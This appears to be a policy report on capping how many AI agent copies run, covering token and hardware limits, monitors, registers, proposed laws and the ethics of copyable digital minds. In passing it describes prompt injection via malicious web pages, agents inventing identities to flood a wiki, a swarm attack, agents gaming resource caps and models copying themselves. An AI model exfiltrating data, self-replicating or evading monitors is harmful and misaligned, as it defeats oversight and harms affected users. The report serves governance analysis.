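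| Agents able to exchange messages | Joint plans and shared discoveries | What an isolated agent does alone |

A limit on tokens handles both the fast agent and the constantly replaced one correctly. It also tracks how much computing power automated monitoring needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system, which inspects every token a model generates, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power it monitors. By that measure, monitoring one fast agent takes as much computing power as monitoring a hundred slow ones that together generate the same number of tokens. But a command that deletes a database may take only 20 tokens, so a limit of a million tokens an hour would still allow 50,000 such commands.

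Operators could also limit computing power in the chips themselves. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes chips that stop after a licensed amount of computation, run no faster than a set speed, or connect only to approved chips. It acknowledges that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms may require lower limits. It proposes that governments set such limits by law, starting at 10²⁰ operations a second for one AI system. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, that limit would still allow a million copies.

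An agent's permissions are a better guide to how dangerous it is than the number of copies running. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, Tsipursky proposes an "authority budget", the most power an agent may use without a person's approval. For example, an agent that manages a network could read its traffic data and recommend changes, but could not reset passwords or spend money. Some developers already set similar limits. Of 35 participants in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 15 restricted agents to predetermined actions or outputs, 8 limited their tools, and 7 required users to confirm, approve or revise what agents did.

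Permissions are harder to assess once agents cooperate. Tsipursky points out that a group of agents combining passwords, tools and information can have more power than any one agent's permissions suggest. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, the two can leak the records once they can exchange messages. An operator who limits permissions therefore also has to limit messages between agents and test that limit. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

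### The ceiling that hardware sets

Even without a cap in software, the number of agents that can generate text at the same time has a physical limit:

most agents generating at once = tokens per second from all servers ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose four replicas each produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 10,000 in total. The table shows how many agents they can serve under different conditions.

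| Conditions | Generating at once | At work, including those waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second per agent | 200 | 200 |
| The same, but agents wait for tools 80% of the time | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 tokens a second per agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 per agent, with software that doubles the servers' output | 400 | 400 |
| 50 per agent, with a larger model that halves the output | 100 | 100 |

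(Limited memory can lower these numbers.)

The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run together wrote roughly 410,000 tokens a second, or about 41 each. Servers with a tenth of that output could have run 1,000 agents at the same speed, or all 10,000 at about 4 tokens a second. Hardware therefore limits the total amount of work more firmly than it limits the number of agents.

This ceiling holds even if the register fails or an agent gains control of it, provided that the agents cannot reach other machines, so it can serve as independent evidence in a safety case. For a large AI company, though, the ceiling of the whole fleet is far too high to protect anyone. It becomes useful when the operator runs a risky project on its own small set of servers, isolated from the rest.

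### What a cap costs

How much a cap slows the work depends on the task. If 10,000 files need two minutes of checking each, 200 agents finish in 1 hour 40 minutes and 20 agents take almost 17 hours. On other tasks, a low cap does little harm to the results. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, the researchers at NTT Research and Harvard who devised the flag game found that clear instructions and communication strategies affected a group's results more than adding agents did. Groups that mixed models also did better than groups that used only one.

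Companies that cap AI spending show how such limits work in practice. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple is limiting each engineer to $200 of tokens a day. At the marketing agency Roast, a cap led some staff to stop using AI for repetitive work that ordinary software might do better. The worry about caps is that people will experiment less.

Caps also tend to rise. The media agency PMG limits staff to $50 a day, but those who reach the limit more than once can get a larger budget. Draftbit, a tool for building apps, allows one agent at a time on its cheapest plans, 5 or 10 on more expensive ones, and sets no fixed limit for large companies. This makes commercial sense, but it leaves the customers able to run the most agents without a fixed limit. Developers also feel pressure to accept risk for the sake of efficiency. One developer interviewed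 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that everyone knows the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

Agents can also treat a cap as a target. In a simulation in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), agents requested shares of a common resource. When their real need was low, agents pursuing the group's total welfare asked for exactly the maximum in 16 of 256 decisions if they could see the cap, and in 2 of 256 if they couldn't. For the model GPT-4.1 Mini, average efficiency was 0.83 with no cap, 0.90 with a visible cap, 0.96 with a hidden cap and 0.97 with a charge for congestion. The paper treats these comparisons as exploratory, and the cap applied to the resource rather than to the number of agents. Still, charging each team more for every additional agent might discourage waste better than a fixed allowance that teams learn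 to use up, though it would be weak protection against an agent that doesn't pay for the copies it runs.

The main safety drawback of a limit on copies is that it gives teams a reason to make each agent more powerful. A team that may run only 5 agents where it used to run 50 may choose a larger model, let each agent work longer, and give each one the permissions for ten jobs, all of which increase the damage that any one agent can do.

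Stronger agents do not necessarily behave better as a group. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents decided separately whether to use a shared resource with limited capacity. With four agents and room for two, agents that each flipped a coin would overload it 31% of the time. Large models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and small models 53.8%. The runs differed in more than model size, so the effect of size is uncertain. But both large and small models did worse than coin flips, and four agents were enough to cause overloads.

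### Many limited agents instead of one general agent

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, challenge the idea that fewer agents are safer. They propose building systems from several specialised agents and limiting each one's abilities, knowledge and resources. A single general agent is a central point of failure, and its harmful abilities are hard to remove without damaging the useful ones. With specialists, an operator can trace a failure to one component and fix or disable it while the rest keep working.

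Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can access private data, read untrusted web pages and communicate with the outside world. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because instructions on a malicious web page could lead the assistant to send the private data out. Hyland and colleagues would not give one agent all three abilities. An operator could use one agent to read the web, another to search the private files and a third to send messages. This takes three agents instead of one, but no single agent can both read a private file and send it out.

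The separation works only if the agents are restricted in what they can send each other. If the three can exchange any text they like, an instruction from the web page can pass from one to the next, and together they have the same dangerous combination as the single agent. The web reader might instead return only a date and a price in a fixed form, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent needs limits too. Hyland and colleagues warn that a coordinator with every tool and all the information would recreate the single general agent at a higher level.

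*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) formalizes rules of this kind. Each agent has a role, and a subagent may use only the resources listed for its role. Starting subagents is itself a permission, so an operator can withhold it from most roles. Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not enforce such limits on resources.

Hyland and colleagues make their proposal in a position paper that relies heavily on comparisons with cells, firms and markets. They do not claim that systems of specialised agents are better in all circumstances. They accept that specialists give less general ability for the same computing power, and that groups bring new problems, such as collusion. It is also unclear how specialised the agents would be in practice. Operators today often give different tools to copies of one general model. This limits each copy's permissions but not its abilities, and the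 copies still share the same faults.

The proposal nevertheless shows where premise 4 holds. If two systems use the same model, permissions and connections, the one with fewer copies is usually safer. If they differ in any of these, the number of copies is not enough to determine which is safer. An operator could therefore set a separate cap for each role, such as 50 agents that read, 2 that edit and 1 that sends messages outside the company. The register would then have to record each agent's role, and raising the messaging cap from 1 to 2 would deserve more scrutiny than raising the reading cap from 50 to 100.

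## Who decides how many copies may run

A company that allows only one message-sending agent to run can raise the cap to two the next morning. People outside the company can find out and object only if they can see the cap and have some power over it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can limit | What they had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or deploying firm | Its own runs and bills | Agents and spending, within the product's settings | Mostly set budgets |
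| Developer, for its customers | Every request to its servers | Whatever its software or servers check | Set default caps, many of them adjustable |
| Developer, for itself | All its own agents, if it counts them | All of them | Built registers and monitors |
| Cloud provider | Rented hardware and network traffic | Hardware per customer | Set quotas to manage capacity and payment |
| State | What companies publish or have to report | Whatever it can put into law and enforce | Required risk assessments and reports |
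| States by treaty | What each lets the others verify | Whatever they all agree on | Nothing on the number of copies |

The firm that deploys the agents knows best which of them can move money or delete files, so it is best placed to set a cap for each role. But it sees only its own agents. A developer that sells access to a model sees requests from all its customers and could notice, for example, 500 accounts whose agents act in coordination. It can also change the limits for everyone in a day, as Anthropic did with Claude Code five times between June and August 2026. However, the developer earns more when customers run more agents, and customers who find a cap too tight can move to a competitor.

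A cloud provider can count the chips a customer rents but usually not the agents those chips serve. As the hardware example showed, the same four replicas can serve 200 agents or 1,000. The provider's strongest power is to close an account, which stops every copy running on it. It has less reason to do so when it owns a stake in the customer, as Amazon does in Anthropic. It has no such power over a developer that runs its own data centres.

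Only a state can bind all of these at once, but without their help it sees very little.

### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how many agents it was running for its own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figure as about 30,000 at any one time in August, on the company's most-used internal platform. Outsiders could only have guessed the number before then, since even Anthropic's customers can't work out from their bills what the company runs internally.

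The 30,000 figure is for agents running at the same time, so the total over a day was probably much higher. If the average agent worked for two hours, 360,000 agents would have run each day. If one person can follow fewer than ten agents, as Davenport believes, Anthropic would have needed more than 3,000 people watching at all times.

It uses monitors instead. According to Mint, an automated check examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the check analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A separate system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. These figures, all Anthropic's own, show that monitors can greatly reduce how much people have to review, but they don't measure how many serious problems the monitors missed.

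CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, calls the disclosure "one of the most detailed public windows" into how leading companies develop AI. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly. A day earlier, OpenAI had promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and released six. However, a list of incidents doesn't show how many agents were running.

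A company that publishes such a number voluntarily can stop publishing it or change what it counts. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rise in that share would suggest machines were doing more of the work, but it could come from larger models as easily as from more copies. A figure for concurrent agents would be a useful addition if every company counted the same way. Anthropic's figure covers one platform in one month, and it is unclear whether it includes agents that were waiting.

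### Rules that leave the number to the companies

The main rules for developers of advanced AI address risks and don't limit how many copies may run. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of models, and to report certain serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law.

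None of these three sets a maximum number of instances. A developer could comply while running 300 agents or 300,000, as long as it assessed and reported the risks as required. The number still matters indirectly, because a risk assessment that was sound for 300 agents may be wrong for 300,000. A regulator could therefore ask a developer how many agents its assessment assumed and how many it has run since.

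The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. According to Newsday (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release. Developers can decline to take part, and a check before release comes too late for agents that the developer is already running internally, like those in the Hugging Face incident. The government had not published the framework by September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to do so.

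On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models, including to ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It will have an internal team check that these controls work and an independent external auditor assess them. It will also appoint an independent board committee to oversee the monitoring and both sets of checks.

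None of the accord's four commitments mentions the number of instances. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. An external auditor could still confirm that a company keeps to any cap it has set, or point out that its monitors were built for far fewer agents than it now runs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could include a common way of counting instances.

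### Bills that would limit the model

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would limit what an AI system can do, regardless of how many copies run. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026), it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to develop or distribute advanced models. The department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

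A limit on capability is attractive if the main danger is a single system that people can't control, because even one copy would be too many. But a company with a permit for a weaker model could apparently run as many copies as it liked. The ban covers systems able to plan and carry out actions that could take control away from humanity. Its effect on the number of copies would depend largely on whether it also covers a large group of permitted agents that can do this only together.

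The bill was still in committee in November. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that it was gaining support as the Democrats prepared to take the majority in Congress. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trump, who has rejected new rules for AI, could also veto it.

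Anthropic has drafted a much narrower bill, which became public in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes how it would work. An independent evaluator would periodically examine a developer and its models. The evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce if it found a risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the developer's loss of control over a model or its agents could cause $1 billion in damage or kill or injure more than 50 people. The department would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

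According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a judge could block a model's release or its "continued operation". Blocking operation would cap the number of copies at zero. Neither report mentions a power to order fewer copies, which a judge might grant more readily than a complete halt. The procedure suits a danger that builds up over weeks, but it would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Truthout objects that developers could pay their own evaluators and that no other federal agency could act.

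### Outlawing large swarms

Davenport's *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) makes the most direct proposal about numbers, which is to outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can supervise only small groups of agents, though he does not oppose agents in general. He cites Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources. Google DeepMind researchers also draw on her work in a paper on swarms, arguing that shared rules depend above all on how easily people can monitor one another. They hope that agents will monitor other agents, though they call this an unsolved problem, while Davenport would rather keep groups small enough for people to monitor.

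Such a ban is appealing partly because an inspector wouldn't have to judge how intelligent a model is or predict what it might do. However, Davenport doesn't say how large a swarm must be to be illegal. A limit of ten would forbid the rewriting of Bun and probably METR's use of agents to review the Hugging Face transcripts. A higher limit would allow more useful work but would no longer match his reason for having a limit.

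A ban would also have failed to prevent the incident that did most to prompt it. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, so if the law had forbidden groups of more than 100 agents that exchange messages, OpenAI would have thought it was complying. To cover such a case, the law would have to make companies responsible for keeping agents apart, and inspectors would have to test the isolation as well as count the agents.

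People who use swarms to commit crimes would ignore the ban. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write about disinformation swarms in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*: "We cannot ban our way out". They want platforms to look continuously for accounts that are too well coordinated to be a coincidence, and to make manipulation more expensive. This is a good argument against relying on a ban to stop fraud and propaganda, but a weaker one against a ban aimed at a few large companies, which have offices, auditors and a lot to lose.

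### Licences enforced in chips

A hardware limit could work even against an operator who wanted to break it. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes that a "governor", which could be a government agency, license small amounts of computation at a time on the metered chips mentioned earlier. The governor could then stop a model by withholding the next licence.

Aguirre's case rests on how few companies make the most advanced chips. Software is easy to copy and send across borders, but a government could enforce a rule on these chips with the cooperation of a few firms. Phones already use similar security features to refuse unapproved operating systems and to become useless to thieves. He also thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware needed for a first version.

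A licence for a total amount of computation doesn't limit how many copies run at once. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second for each copy, running 10,000 copies for a day takes about 8.6 × 10²² operations. A licence for that total would also cover 240,000 copies for an hour. To prevent that, a regulator would have to limit the speed of the computation too, as Aguirre also proposes.

Before any limits took effect, he would have companies report every model that they run at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is about 10,000 copies by the same estimate. Companies would first send careful estimates every quarter, and would later have to attach cryptographic proof of the computation to each output. Even the quarterly estimates would regularly give a government the kind of information that it now gets only when a company volunteers it.

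Aguirre concedes that his plan would become harder to maintain as chips improve, because smaller and smaller groups of them would reach the limit, and eventually a single chip might. He also expects resistance over privacy. His limits also depend on what counts as one system, which he defines as connected neural networks and other software. A company that ran a million separate copies could therefore argue that each was a separate system, far below the limit. The most serious objection is probably that whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's AI.

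### Identifiers and registries

The news agency IANS reported a more modest plan on 21 September in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks.

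Identifying agents is useful whether or not their number is capped. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network needs to know whom to call, and nobody can enforce a cap without telling agents apart. If every agent carried an identifier linked to its operator, a regulator could count all of a company's agents, including any that their own department had forgotten.

Agents can also invent identities. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes how agents that called themselves OpenAI systems took over an almost abandoned wiki for German programmers. They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities they had invented. From these names alone, nobody could tell whether 37 or 3,700 agents had written the posts. An identifier therefore has to come from a system that the agents can't control, such as the provider's servers,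 and websites would have to turn away agents without one. That would also shut out honest programs whose owners had not registered them. A person running a downloaded model on their own computer has no provider to issue the identifier.

In Common Dreams, Tsipursky argues that Congress should regulate what agents are permitted to do, along the lines of his authority budgets. He thinks permissions are easier to observe than intelligence, because an agent either can or cannot reach a protected database. Agents with more authority would need stronger safeguards, including rate limits and a reliable way to shut them down. A register that recorded agents' permissions as well as their identities would serve his purpose better than a count of agents.

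### Red lines against self-replication

Some scientists have called for a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. In March 2024, researchers from China and Western countries, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing on red lines for AI development. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. It gave self-replication without human authorisation as one example of what the agreement could forbid.

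A ban on models copying themselves onto other people's machines might be easier to agree on than a maximum number of agents. Companies would give up very little, since hardly any legitimate business needs a model that does this. Rival states share an interest in preventing it, because a self-replicating system could spread to any of them.

The wording is hard to apply to ordinary products. A Claude Code subagent that starts another subagent creates a second instance of the same model, often without a person approving that particular step. If the red line covers this, it forbids a feature that many developers use. If the user's general permission at the start of the session counts as approval, a person could approve almost anything in advance. Distinguishing new instances on the operator's machines from copies on somebody else's would solve most of this problem, and the signatories probably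 had that distinction in mind.

The Beijing statement also concerns what a system is *able* to do. Models have already copied themselves when researchers asked them to and prepared the environment, so they may already have crossed the line if it is read literally. A ban on letting a model copy itself to outside machines would be easier to enforce than a ban on the ability, although inspectors might discover a violation only after the copies had spread.

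### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. Franzen reports that Anthropic committed to the first step of his plan, giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems and training processes. The evaluators can report incidents independently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same a few hours later. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic wants to take evaluators from several organisations.

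Giving evaluators the same access as employees could be the most useful measure companies had promised for checking the number of copies. An evaluator could check the company's reported figure of 30,000 agents, find agents on other platforms, and see whether anyone had quietly raised a cap. These checks would not require a new law or a new chip. But if an evaluator found 60,000 agents instead of 30,000, they could only publish the discrepancy. The company could keep running the agents, and it decides which evaluators to invite.

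Before the embedded evaluators began, Anthropic let METR review sensitive data and interview its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding was unflattering for a company whose head was calling for a slowdown, which suggests that METR reached its own conclusions. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others speed up too.

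War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes a wider problem: the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which they are scrutinized. It warns that the calls to slow down could become restraint for show.

### Open weights, privacy and rivals

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the number of copies. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot count or recall the instances. If 10,000 people each run one replica that serves 50 agents, there are 500,000 agents in total, although nobody runs more than 50. A rule that applied only to large companies would cover none of these agents, and extending it to everyone would require inspections of private homes.

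How much this matters depends on whether the agents work together. Half a million agents with one purpose are a greater concern than half a million that sort their owners' email. To do most kinds of harm, a single group needs a lot of hardware in one place or a way to control many scattered machines. Chip licences would also apply to open models, but only on chips with the necessary features. Supporters of open weights also have a strong reason to resist controls on copying, since published models are one of the few protections against two or three companies deciding who may use AI.

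Inspectors can check a cap by counting instances, without reading what users write. Aguirre suggests that the chips report only technical measurements, and that anyone be able to inspect the reporting software to confirm that it records nothing else. Even a count can reveal secrets, though. A competitor who learned that a company had tripled its research agents in a week might guess that a new model was nearly ready. To avoid this, the company could send the count to an evaluator, who would publish only whether the company had stayed below the cap.

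This protects privacy but makes the check less useful for safety. To judge the danger, an inspector also needs to know what permissions the agents have and what they are connected to, which reveals much more about the company and its customers.

Competition makes companies reluctant to be the first to limit their agents. If one developer halves its research agents and its rivals don't, it falls behind, and the world still has almost as many agents as before. Amodei therefore wants companies to coordinate. But competitors that agree to produce less can break antitrust law in the United States and elsewhere, so a joint cap would probably need government approval. States have the same incentive, and no government above them can approve or enforce a limit. Each would want proof that the others were keeping to the limit, but would hesitate to let foreign inspectors into its most important data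 centres.

### The power to allocate copies

If agents do a large share of a society's work, permission to run them becomes much like permission to hire people. The Decoder reports a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A regulator who doubled the number of agents one firm could run, but left its rival's limit unchanged, could decide which of them survived.

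A limited number of permits is hard to hand out fairly. An auction would favour the richest companies. Equal shares would lead companies to split into subsidiaries to claim more shares. Giving permits to whoever already runs the most agents would preserve the current leaders' advantage. A regulator could also award permits for good safety cases, but this would give the people who judge the cases great discretion.

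A limit on how many agents each company may run, say 50,000, restrains the largest companies and leaves small ones alone, so it can reduce concentration. If the limit is instead on the national total, say one million agents, every permit becomes valuable, and so does the power to decide who gets them.

Without any public limit, developers already decide how many copies may run. By default, Claude Code lets a customer run up to 20 subagents at once in a session, while Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on one internal platform. The comparison is a little unfair, because the larger figure covers many employees and a customer can open many sessions or raise the cap. Anthropic sets both numbers without input from anyone outside the company.

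Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents strictly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. If agents on two platforms together push up the price of a flat, each platform can truthfully say that its own agents followed its rules. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. For caps, one body could set the limit, another could count the copies and a court could hear complaints. A government that set the limit and exempted its own military or police would be more dangerous than most companies, because nobody could easily take its copies away.

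### Minds that can copy themselves

All these proposals treat copies as tools that belong to somebody. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom instead consider that some future AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and perhaps a claim to rights. They argue that easy copying would then upset arrangements that work well enough among humans.

Human populations grow slowly because pregnancy takes months and children take many years to grow up. A digital mind could copy itself as fast as it could get hardware. If the number of copies doubled every day, one mind would become more than a billion in 30 days. Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within a small part of a human life.

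If each of these minds had a vote, a minority could win any election by making enough copies that agreed with it. Unlike fake accounts in an online poll, these copies would be real voters. Similarly, if a state divided $1 billion a year equally among a million minds, each would receive $1,000. After the population had doubled ten times, each would receive about $1, including those that had made no copies. A society therefore can't promise every mind both an equal vote and enough to live on unless it limits reproduction.

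Limits on human reproduction gravely interfere with people's freedom, and governments that imposed them have done great harm. But people can have reproductive freedom partly because they reproduce slowly, so digital minds with equal moral status might not have a claim to the same freedom. A rule that applied to everyone who creates digital minds, human or not, would also be less discriminatory than one that applied only to digital minds. It might require creators to provide for each copy, which would protect the common fund but would not keep the copies from swaying votes.

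Nobody has established that the agents of 2026 are minds of this kind, and Shulman and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. But if some later systems are, it will matter how an operator keeps to a cap. Refusing to start another copy harms nobody who already exists, but lowering a cap from 200 to 100 could mean ending 100 copies, unless the operator lets them finish or stores their state to continue later.
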